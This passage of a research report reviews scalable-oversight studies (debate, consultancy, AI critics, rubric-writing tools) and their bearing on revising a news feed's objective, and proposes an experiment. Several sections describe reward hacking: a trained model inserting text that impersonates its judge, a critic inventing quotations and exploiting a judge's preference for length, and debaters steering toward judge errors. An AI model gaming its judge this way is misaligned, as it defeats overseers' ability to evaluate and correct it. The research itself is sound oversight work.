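Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm asks the person about outcomes instead of rewards, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" In simulated grid worlds with up to 144 squares, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average, and its plans met every expectation. Plans from a simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations. The tests assumed that the algorithm was told in advance what the person's mistaken beliefs were and that every answer was correct.

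The framework takes the expectations as given. A team may sincerely expect a feed to maximize the time people spend on it and later regret this. No fact about switches or feeds would settle whether the team was wrong to expect it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* by leaving out value judgments. They outline how a company might argue that a research agent trained through debate is safe, and limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to be less systematically biased.

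Judges also make mistakes about facts. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Trained debaters may steer toward those questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates. The paper proposes letting the challenger overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions, so that a claimant wins only if its argument still holds after the changes. A claim that an objective is acceptable in every situation would generally fail this test, because the challenger needs to overwrite only one answer.

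### What a bound on the person's mistakes would require

Formal analyses of debate usually treat the human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead allow for a person who carries out checks incorrectly. In their protocol, a large language model defends a fixed claim while the person checks details of it. One failed check rejects the claim. Each passed check adds evidence, in an amount that depends on two bounds:

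- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

Together they limit the chance that a false claim passes a real check:

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate they will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. They also prove that the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all checks, of the model's chance of answering adequately and the person's chance of checking correctly.

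Their example is a conference schedule that should have no conflicts. Suppose it must meet 100 requirements and the person checks one at random each time. A schedule with a single conflict passes a correct check 99 percent of the time, so q is 0.99. If the person checks correctly 90 percent of the time, q̄ is 0.991, and keeping δ at 5 percent takes 332 passed checks. With a person that reliable, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero, because one mistake in 332 checks may reject it. Even with a model that always answers adequately, the person could make no more than about one mistake in 2,800 checks if the chance of accepting a good schedule is to be guaranteed at 90 percent.

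For a feed's objective, the team would need to know all of these numbers. To find q, they would need a complete list of the relevant situations, or at least a minimum share of them in which an unacceptable objective fails. Without either, q could be 1, so a passed check is no evidence. The value of c would have to hold after any exchange, including one in which the model presents a bad feed in the best possible light. To estimate c, the team would also need to know when the person had judged a feed correctly, but there is no answer key for values. For the guarantee about true claims, they would also need to know how often the model predicts a future system's behavior well enough for the person to check it.

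Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover preference elicitation, contested judgments, or claims about how a program behaves on every input. Asking whether an objective is acceptable in every situation usually involves all three. They also note that the theorems apply to a single review of a fixed claim. If an assistant keeps drafting unacceptable objectives and each has a 5 percent chance of passing review, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent after 10 drafts and 64 percent after 20. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over 20 drafts, the team could lower δ to 0.25 percent for each, which would double the number of checks each draft must pass.

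A dialogue without properly designed checks may not protect against false answers. In one simulation on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a language model questioned a stronger one without following the protocol's rules. The weaker model accepted 32 percent of the false initial answers unchanged and 25 percent of the true ones.

### One mistake in an objective and many mistakes about outputs

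Even with equal error rates, mistakes in an objective have different consequences from mistakes about outputs. Suppose people are wrong 5 percent of the time, and 1,000 outputs depend on their decisions. They might judge each output separately, or choose one objective that governs all 1,000. For simplicity, assume that a bad objective makes every output bad and a good one makes none bad. If the decisions are independent, then:

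standard deviation = outputs per decision × √(number of decisions × 0.05 × 0.95)

| Decisions | Outputs per decision | Expected bad outputs | Standard deviation | Chance of no bad outputs | Chance that at least half are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 7 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 22 | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 69 | 60% | 0.006% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 218 | 95% | 5% |

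With separate verdicts, the team will almost certainly get some bad outputs, but never a disaster. A single objective usually produces no bad outputs, but has a 5 percent chance of making all of them bad. The expected number of bad outputs is 50 either way, so a team that looks only at the average will miss the difference.

Separate verdicts are safer only to the extent that their errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation for 1,000 verdicts would rise from 7 to 69, the same as for 10 independent decisions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that errors will be correlated when AI systems help, because the systems share weights, data and training methods. The post version adds that debate and recursive reward modeling may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

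The table also assumes that no system is optimizing against the mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus random noise, and describes reward hacking as optimization that increases the bias. Buhl and colleagues similarly expect random errors to average out during training, and worry about the systematic ones.

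Suppose a rubric overrates 5 percent of posts so badly that they outscore all the others. A feed that picks one post at random shows an overrated post 5 percent of the time. With the same rubric, a feed that picks the highest-scoring of 14 random posts shows one about half the time, and a feed that picks from 100 shows one more than 99 percent of the time. Verdicts about outputs pose the same risk if developers use them for training, but a moderator's one-off decision to remove a post does not. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related point that when humans review AI research, optimization leaves behind the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

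### When faster revision helps

A team with an AI assistant might revise its objective 20 times a year instead of 10. Suppose each revision still has an independent 5 percent chance of being bad, and a bad objective stays in place until the next revision:

| | 10 revisions a year | 20 revisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no bad revision | 60% | 36% |
| Expected number of bad revisions | 0.5 | 1 |
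| Time that each bad objective lasts | 5.2 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Expected time under a bad objective | 2.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

If harm grows in proportion to time, the faster schedule doesn't change the expected harm from bad revisions. If harm grows with the square of the time, as it roughly does when a system drifts steadily away from a good state, each bad revision does a quarter of the damage and the expected total halves. The faster schedule would then reduce expected harm unless working faster doubled the team's error rate to 10 percent. But if a single bad revision can do its full damage immediately, the faster schedule doubles the expected harm. Revising more often also keeps a good proxy from becoming outdated, a benefit the table leaves out.

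In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Bad behavior then costs little before developers can retrain the system on what happened. He states the goal in terms of three quantities: ρ is the most that one decision can change expected utility, k is the number of decisions before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the loss should be at most a constant times:

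ρ × k × √T

If k is 10 and T is 10,000, this comes to 1,000ρ, and retraining twice as fast halves it. However, Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective. He defined the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good one. Buhl and colleagues add a term, ρ × ε × T, for the mistakes that remain after debate training, where ε is the error rate. If ε is 5 percent, this term adds 500ρ, which faster retraining does not reduce. If halving the delay also doubled the error rate, the total would stay at 1,500ρ, taking the constants as 1.

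Revising an objective can be high-stakes even if every output is low-stakes. If one output can reduce utility by at most one unit and the objective governs 1,000 outputs before the next revision, a bad revision can reduce utility by 1,000 units. Christiano also warns that a low-stakes world can get worse in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. Faster revision would then help only if the team could tell that things were getting worse.

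Frequent correction is not enough for high-stakes decisions. Two of the four main claims in Buhl and colleagues' safety argument fail for such decisions, because a few errors can do unacceptable damage before any retraining. A team facing them should make fewer revisions and check each more thoroughly, or find a way to lower the stakes. For example, it could try a new rubric on 1 percent of users first, which limits the direct harm to a hundredth of what a full launch could do. But this protects only against harms that appear during the trial and at that scale, and an effect on a whole community may take longer to appear and require more users.

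## What studies of assisted judgment found, and which findings bear on objectives

The theory doesn't establish how often people judge correctly, with or without help, and only experiments can measure that. Since 2022, researchers have tested both people and weaker AI models as judges. In nearly all of these experiments, the judge picks one of two answers or marks a single answer right or wrong, the researchers have an answer key, and each verdict settles one question. A team revising a feed's objective has countless possible revisions and no answer key, and its decision governs outputs that nobody has seen yet. A finding from these studies is therefore useful to the team only if it doesn't depend on the features that the team's problem lacks.

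### Critiques that expose errors and omissions

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, a chat with a language model that often made mistakes. People used it to answer hard exam questions and questions about long texts they had too little time to read. They did better than the model alone and better than people without it. An unreliable assistant can therefore help someone who catches enough of its mistakes, and it might help someone revising objectives in the same way when its mistakes are about facts.

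Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticize summaries of a passage. Readers who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, including both false statements and omissions of relevant points. The omissions are an encouraging result because an incomplete objective is mainly a problem of omission. But readers can confirm an omission from a summary by checking the passage. If a company has a written policy that its ranking rubric should implement, a critic could similarly compare the rubric with the policy, but no document lists everything the policy itself should have mentioned.

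*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code and was trained partly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. On naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it made fewer false reports than the model did alone. A programmer can often dismiss a false report in minutes by running the program, but a false report about an objective could lead a team to penalize something harmless, and the team might find out only after retraining the system.

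### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In a debate experiment, the judge has to know less than the debaters. Early researchers mostly arranged this by hiding a text from the judge. Both debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers and whatever the debaters chose to quote. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

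*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent.

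*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added mathematics, coding and logic questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge, a weaker model. Debate still tended to beat consultancy on these questions, but it no longer reliably beat the judge answering without help. An honest debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence from a text the judge can't see, but when the judge can already see everything, the debaters have to improve its reasoning, which is harder.

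A team revising a feed's objective is partly in the position of a judge who can't read the story, because an AI assistant can read millions of posts and usage logs that the team never will. The early results suggest that two opposing assistants would help the team learn what the current objective has done, as long as the team can confirm that quoted posts and figures are genuine. This benefit doesn't depend on having exactly two answers to choose from.

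The prediction fails for the other half of the team's problem. In these experiments, the debaters need no information from the judge. The team's assistants do need to know the team's own values, which they cannot look up, so neither assistant can quote a passage that settles how much diversity is worth.

### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with people, with 507 participants across five experiments. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose a statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned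 a single consultant, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 (against chance) |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
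| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

In the main debate condition, 38 of 92 people were correct before the exchange and 53 were correct after it. That is a real improvement, but the group started below 50%, so it had more room to gain than the consultancy group. After the exchange, the two groups differed by nine points, which chance could explain in groups of this size. The evidence for debate over consultancy therefore comes from how much each group changed.

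Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. A team whose AI assistant proposes one revision and argues for it is in much the same position, and the result predicts that the team will feel surer of its new rubric without having chosen a better one. The harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The researchers made the consultant wrong half the time by design, and an assistant that was wrong one time in ten would do far less harm by persuading people. Researchers can set that rate because they have an answer key, but a company doesn't know how often its assistant is wrong.

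Voting gave the largest gains. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before it and 62.2 percent after. On a factual question, a vote helps because different people make different mistakes. If the question is whether the feed should favor diversity over revenue, a vote measures what the majority wants, and there may be no mistake to correct.

The same debates did little to help AI judges. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or false general belief, its overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 percent with the false one. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Experiments with AI judges are therefore weak evidence about a human team, and most of the other recent experiments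 use AI judges.

### Whether a correction carries over to new cases

An objective applies to situations that nobody discussed when writing it. Suppose a debate about election night convinces an engineer that a rubric rewards outrage. The debate helps the revision only if the engineer also applies the lesson to other situations, such as sports finals and celebrity scandals.

Carro and colleagues came close to testing this. One group read a debate on one statement, then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. A participant might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that commercial supersonic flights existed should do better on that question.

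On the new, related question, 50.6 percent of people chose correctly before the debate and 58.4 percent did afterwards. The 58.4 percent did not differ significantly from guessing, with a p-value of 1.0 adjusted for the number of tests and a confidence interval from 49 to 67 percent. Carro and colleagues nevertheless describe the benefit as transferring, because people did about as well on the related question as others did on the debated one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, and the entire gain on the debated question was 16 points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and almost none.

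This gap matters more for revising objectives than for judging outputs. A moderator who learns from a debate that one post is false can remove it without learning anything else. Revising an objective depends almost entirely on learning that carries over to other cases, which the study did not establish. The study also tested an easy kind of transfer, between facts that follow from one general belief, whereas a reviser has to carry a lesson from one feed to the behavior of a system that has not yet been trained.

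### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when criticism improves a verdict. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which was another copy of that model, chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the other models had no evidence hidden from it. In the consultancy condition, the first model defended its answer and there was no critic.

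The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
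| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt halved the first one to 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so the study can't show which one matters more.

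Most of the improvement came from the critic's first message. The judge's verdicts with and without the later rebuttals matched 94 to 99 percent of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help as much as the critic did, so the benefit there came from independent criticism and not just from more text. The judges improved mainly at recognizing wrong answers. They approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct answers about as often as before.

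For a team with a draft rubric, this predicts that one independent critique is worth getting, but a long exchange may not be. It also fits the theoretical argument that debate is better at rejecting bad objectives than at certifying good ones. Two candidate answers are unnecessary, because the first model could write any answer and the critic could agree with it.

The two conditions are harder to meet for objectives. The critic would have to be better than the team at predicting which rubrics will turn out badly. A company could test this on past revisions whose results it knows, but its records might omit the same attributes that its rubrics omitted. The team would also have to check the critic's claims. A judge of code can trace what a program does with one input, but to check the claim that a rubric will fill the feed with irrelevant citations, a team might have to train a small system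 on the rubric and examine the result. A team without time for that is likely to accept the claim unchecked, as the unsuccessful judges did.

### Assistants that try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that lets models concede a good point, which debaters who must defend fixed positions can't do. Two strong models that had given different answers to an expert-level question looked for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagreed. At each turn, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a weaker model judged the result. The study used 620 multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer.

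Judges were correct 62.1 percent of the time with this method, 49.2 percent with a debate, and 57.0 percent when they read arguments the two models had made without interacting. On average, debating each other made the models less useful to a weak judge than arguing separately.

But the judge contributed very little to the better result. The models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always trusting the stronger model would have given 64.6 percent, slightly more than the method achieved, though a judge may not know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and warn of "agreement traps", in which the two settle on a wrong answer.

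If the method were applied to revision, we would expect two assistants to usually agree on a new rubric and the team to adopt it almost every time. That may be acceptable if the only open question is factual. It would be a poor way to decide what the feed is for, because the assistants would settle the values and the team's approval would be a formality. If neither assistant considered community well-being, their agreement would hide the omission from the team.

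Finding the crux could still help if the assistants stopped there. Suppose one recommends rewarding replies and the other does not. If they agree about how much conversation matters but disagree about whether most replies are angry, someone can count the angry replies. If they agree on the counts but disagree about how much anger is tolerable, the team has to decide. No study has tested whether assistants can sort disagreements about objectives in this way. People could grade such a test by judging whether each disagreement is about facts, without having to decide which values are correct.

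### When a system optimizes against the judge

The studies so far measured judges' verdicts on answers that nobody had optimized to fool them. Bad objectives cause harm when systems are optimized for them, so experiments that train a system on the judge's verdicts are closer to the problem of revising objectives. In such training, the judge's approval is itself an objective, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge approves.

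Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, judged the answers. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results. Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. The model had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training.

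In the debate version, the researchers trained the model that wrote the answers together with a critic that tried to convince the judge each answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained directly on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. A developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training, and so needs a method that doesn't get worse with too much of it.

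The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but made the critiques somewhat less clear. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable. So rebuttals can help in training, even though Elasky and colleagues found they added little to single verdicts.

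In one of the less successful variants, the critic stayed fixed while the other model learned, and the results were no better than with no critic and sometimes worse. A team is also using a fixed critic if it has a critic examine a rubric once, approves the rubric, and then trains a system on it for months. This critic doesn't see the system's outputs either. The result suggests that a single critique at the time of approval, however good, would give little protection against ways of exploiting the rubric that appear later. The team would need to keep using the critic during training.

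It may also matter whether the judge can change. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares the two methods in an image-classification game where agents choose which parts of an image to reveal. With a fixed judge, consultancy got worse as the agent became more capable, while debate held steady. When the researchers trained the judge on the agents' current behavior, consultancy did about as well as debate. In this report's terms, retraining the judge is a revision of the objective. This is a toy setting, but it suggests that revising the objective often enough can provide some of the benefit debate has when the objective is fixed.

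Retraining works only if someone can recognize the mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) suggests juries as a remedy for a judge's systematic errors, but predicts that a jury will preserve any error its members share. Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI juries. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58 to 64 percent, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51 to 48 percent. Similarly, if everyone on a feed team wrongly assumes that more engagement means happier users, adding a colleague who assumes the same will not expose the error.

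### Judging many rules at once

An objective often contains many criteria, and a judge who applies each one well alone may not apply them well together. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked AI models whether an answer broke a rule, first showing them that rule alone and then a set of rules that included it. In one example, an answer told a user to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting that they consult a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

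The inconsistency was nearly always in the lenient direction and grew with the number of rules. Training the judge and clarifying the rules helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. A feed team could therefore see an AI assistant catch every violation of a new criterion in isolated tests, then find that it misses some once the criterion is added to a rubric of fifty. Adding criteria to cover omissions could also make the assistant miss more violations of the existing ones. Detecting this inconsistency requires neither two candidate answers nor an answer key, since a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once. The finding concerns AI judges, however, and people may behave differently.

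Someone revising an objective also has to imagine outputs that do not exist yet. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited counterfactual reasoning, biased judgment, contested values, limited attention and limited expertise. Experiments on debate have mostly studied bias and expertise. Predicting how a news feed would change under a different rubric takes more counterfactual reasoning than judging which of two statements about supersonic aircraft is true.

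### An experiment on revision

He and Dragan's study of 14 robotics experts had people revise an objective and then measured the behavior it produced, but it did not compare opposing assistants with a single one. An experiment could combine its outcome measure with the comparison groups from research on debate. The following design is a proposal, and it uses a simulated news feed:

1. A separate panel of people describes what they want from a feed and makes trade-offs between the attributes they mention. The researchers use these answers to write the simulator's true utility function.
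2. The researchers randomly choose some attributes to withhold. Neither participants nor assistants learn what these are, see their values or know their weights.
3. Each participant receives an objective that covers only a few attributes, together with sample feeds and user comments from a system that has optimized it.
4. The participant revises the objective over four rounds with equal time limits. After each round, a new system optimizes the revision briefly and the participant sees new samples.
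5. The final objective goes to a more capable system, which optimizes it in situations that the participant never saw.
6. The researchers score the result on the true utility, and separately on the withheld attributes.

The samples have to contain evidence of the withheld attributes, or no amount of help would let anyone identify them better than by guessing. If well-being is one of them, some user comments might mention quarrels or lost sleep.

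The report's running example shows why the score should include withheld attributes. Suppose the first objective covers revenue and engagement quality, and well-being is withheld. One participant adds diversity. After full optimization, revenue, engagement quality and diversity are each at about 5.8 and well-being is at zero, for a utility of 17.3. Another participant adds diversity and well-being, which puts all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. On the three visible attributes alone, the first revision would score higher, 17.3 to 15.

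Participants would work in one of four groups. The fourth separates the effect of opposition from the effect of having two assistants:

| Group | Help | Prediction from existing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | The baseline |
| One assistant | It proposes a revision and defends it | More confidence, with little or no gain in utility |
| Opposing assistants | One proposes a revision and the other attacks it | A gain if the critic predicts failures better than the participant does, and the participant checks its claims |
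| Separate assistants | Each proposes a revision without seeing the other's | A smaller gain than with opposition, if criticism is what helps |

In half of the sessions with help, the researchers would secretly instruct the proposing assistant to favor a revision they know does badly. This corresponds to assigning a consultant the wrong answer. It would show whether opposition protects people from a bad adviser or only improves on a good one. The researchers could also vary the share of bad advice, which debate studies have usually fixed at half.

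Elasky and colleagues' two conditions can be measured here. Before the main task, participants and critics would each predict which objective in a pair gives the higher utility, and the simulator would provide the correct answers. During the task, software would record whether participants test a critic's objection on a trial run before acting on it. The final step measures transfer because it scores only situations that nobody discussed.

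The experiment would need about 85 people per group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between any two of the first three groups, with 80 percent power and a correction for three comparisons. A fourth group of the same size would bring the total to about 340 people, fewer than Carro and colleagues recruited. Each participant's objective would require its own training run, which is practical in a small simulator but not on a real platform.

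The researchers should run the final optimization at several strengths, because a group that looks best after light optimization could end up worst under stronger optimization. They should also report the lowest value among the withheld attributes, because an average could hide a collapse in one of them.

The experiment would use the panel's answers in place of an answer key about values, so it would test how well people serve aims that others have already stated. It could not show whether help improves the aims themselves. To test that, participants would have to revise an objective for themselves, use the resulting feed for some months, and then say whether they would make the same revision again. Even then, a persuasive assistant might have changed the standard they use to answer.

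## What is known about people revising objectives with AI help

In a simulator, researchers can check a revised objective against the true utility function because they wrote that function themselves. They can't do this when people revise real objectives, since nobody has a list of the right criteria for an essay or the right weights for a news feed. Researchers have to measure something else instead, and each substitute measure can miss a bad revision.

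### What researchers score instead

One substitute is agreement with an expert. In the lunar-lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the expert was one of the researchers, who had picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. A reward can match the expert's choices on all 15 and still go wrong in a situation that no clip shows, or ignore something that matters to other people but not to this expert. Experts also disagree with each other, more on some questions than on others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters' scores for whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.83, but their scores for whether it had moved naturally correlated at only 0.54. Many revisions concern how a system does its job, and expert agreement is a less reliable standard for these.

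Researchers can also train a system on the revised objective and watch what it does. This exposes mistakes that nobody would see by reading the objective, but someone still has to define good behavior. Muslimani and colleagues counted a lunar landing as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad, regardless of how much fuel the lander burned. The behavior also depends on the training method. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) warns that designers who judge rewards this way may unintentionally tailor them to one algorithm.

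Researchers can more easily ask the revisers whether they are satisfied. Revisers know things about their own aims that no expert does, but they may be satisfied because the assistant was pleasant or because it persuaded them to want less. Another AI model can easily rate thousands of objectives, but it may miss the same problems as the assistant, particularly if both apply the same criteria for a good objective.

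### How experts do without help

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to train an agent in a tiny grid world. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only in one corner and only when it wasn't thirsty, and it could drink only in another corner. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

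Anyone could check performance on this task by counting the steps without hunger. But 53 percent of the experts wrote rewards that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximized them perfectly would have done something else. And 68 percent overfitted their rewards to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, so the rewards did worse with others.

Booth and colleagues trace some of the failures to experts who treated the reward as a grade for each situation, although the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is fed, 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 when it is hungry and thirsty. This ranks the situations correctly, but an agent that never eats can still earn the higher total. Over 200 steps, an agent that travels between food and water might be fed for 100, only hungry for 50, and hungry and thirsty for 50, earning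 140 points. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking would earn about 160.

The experts here failed to predict what optimization would do, rather than disagreeing about values, and a computer can help with that kind of prediction. In a 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions in the same grid world, with and without a number showing how well each one matched an expert's preferences. They chose a reward function that produced a good agent 41 percent more often when they had the number. As in the lander study, the help was a calculated score, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that argue for a particular revision.

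### Writing rubrics with an AI coach

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 36 people, nearly all of them students, wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. They received AI feedback on their drafts and revised until they were satisfied. The feedback differed between three groups of 12. One group saw only an overall score and a general comment. Another saw scores on a "rubric of rubrics", which covers whether the criteria fit the task, whether the performance levels are distinct and whether the wording is descriptive. The third used the full tool, which also explained these scores and could write an improved rubric that participants could adopt with one click.

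| Feedback | Final score from an AI judge using the rubric of rubrics | Final score from a general AI judge | Rated helpfulness (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score and comment | 78.4 | 76.8 | 1.7 |
| Score for each criterion | 79.7 | 77.4 | 1.1 |
| Full tool | 86.3 | 83.1 | 2.3 |

The full tool's advantage in both final scores is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The first judge applied the standard that the tool had coached people to meet, so its scores partly measure how well they followed the coaching. The general judge's scores reduce this concern, but an AI judge may also give higher scores to rubrics written by an AI model, which participants could adopt without changes. Bai and colleagues compared their AI scores with those of two writing tutors and found close agreement, but the tutors scored essays, and no human expert assessed whether the rubrics had improved.

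A smaller study by Bai and colleagues is more like objective revision, although it had no comparison group. Six people wrote a rubric, used it on a text, and could then change it, which they did about twice on average. One participant noticed that the criterion for organization also measured grammar, and narrowed it. Another found that using the rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but felt overwhelmed by judging the rubric and the essay at the same time.

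### Inferring criteria from comments

People often can't state the criteria they apply. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI model infer a rubric from reviewers' comments on particular passages. The model then used the rubric to predict the comments on the same passages, compared its predictions with the originals, and revised the rubric where they differed, repeating this for ten rounds. The rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine, including a new one against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

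An AI judge scored predicted comments on new texts across nine tasks, and the average score rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. But only two of the tasks used comments from real reviews, where the gains were 0.4 points for research proposals and 0.7 for essays. The average gain was 2.4 points on the other seven, where Yoshida and colleagues had built the comments from existing rubrics. Real reviewers may not have criteria as consistent as a rubric in mind, which would make their criteria harder to recover.

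The method also learns only what reviewers comment on. Applied to moderators' notes on individual posts, it might recover their standards for insults and false claims, but it would probably miss community well-being, which can't be judged from a single post. The reviewers in the study never saw the rubric, so they could not reject a criterion that described their habits but not their aims.

### Starting from the goals

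Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure that looks for goals before it looks for weights:

1. The designer lists the goals of the task and asks why each one matters, until only fundamental goals remain. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both become "minimize cost". The designer then picks measurable outcomes for each goal.
2. An algorithm selects the cheapest adequate set of outcomes from a map of what causes what. It can leave out an outcome if the selected ones account for all its causes.
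3. The designer answers a series of "would you rather" questions about invented pairs of outcomes. Each answer removes roughly half of the weights that are still possible, so ten answers leave about a thousandth of them.

If the feed team asked why clicks matter, it might answer that clicks show people enjoy the feed. It would then see that enjoyment is the goal and that clicks are a doubtful measure of it. Most methods for helping people revise rewards start from a fixed set of features and don't prompt people to ask why those features matter.

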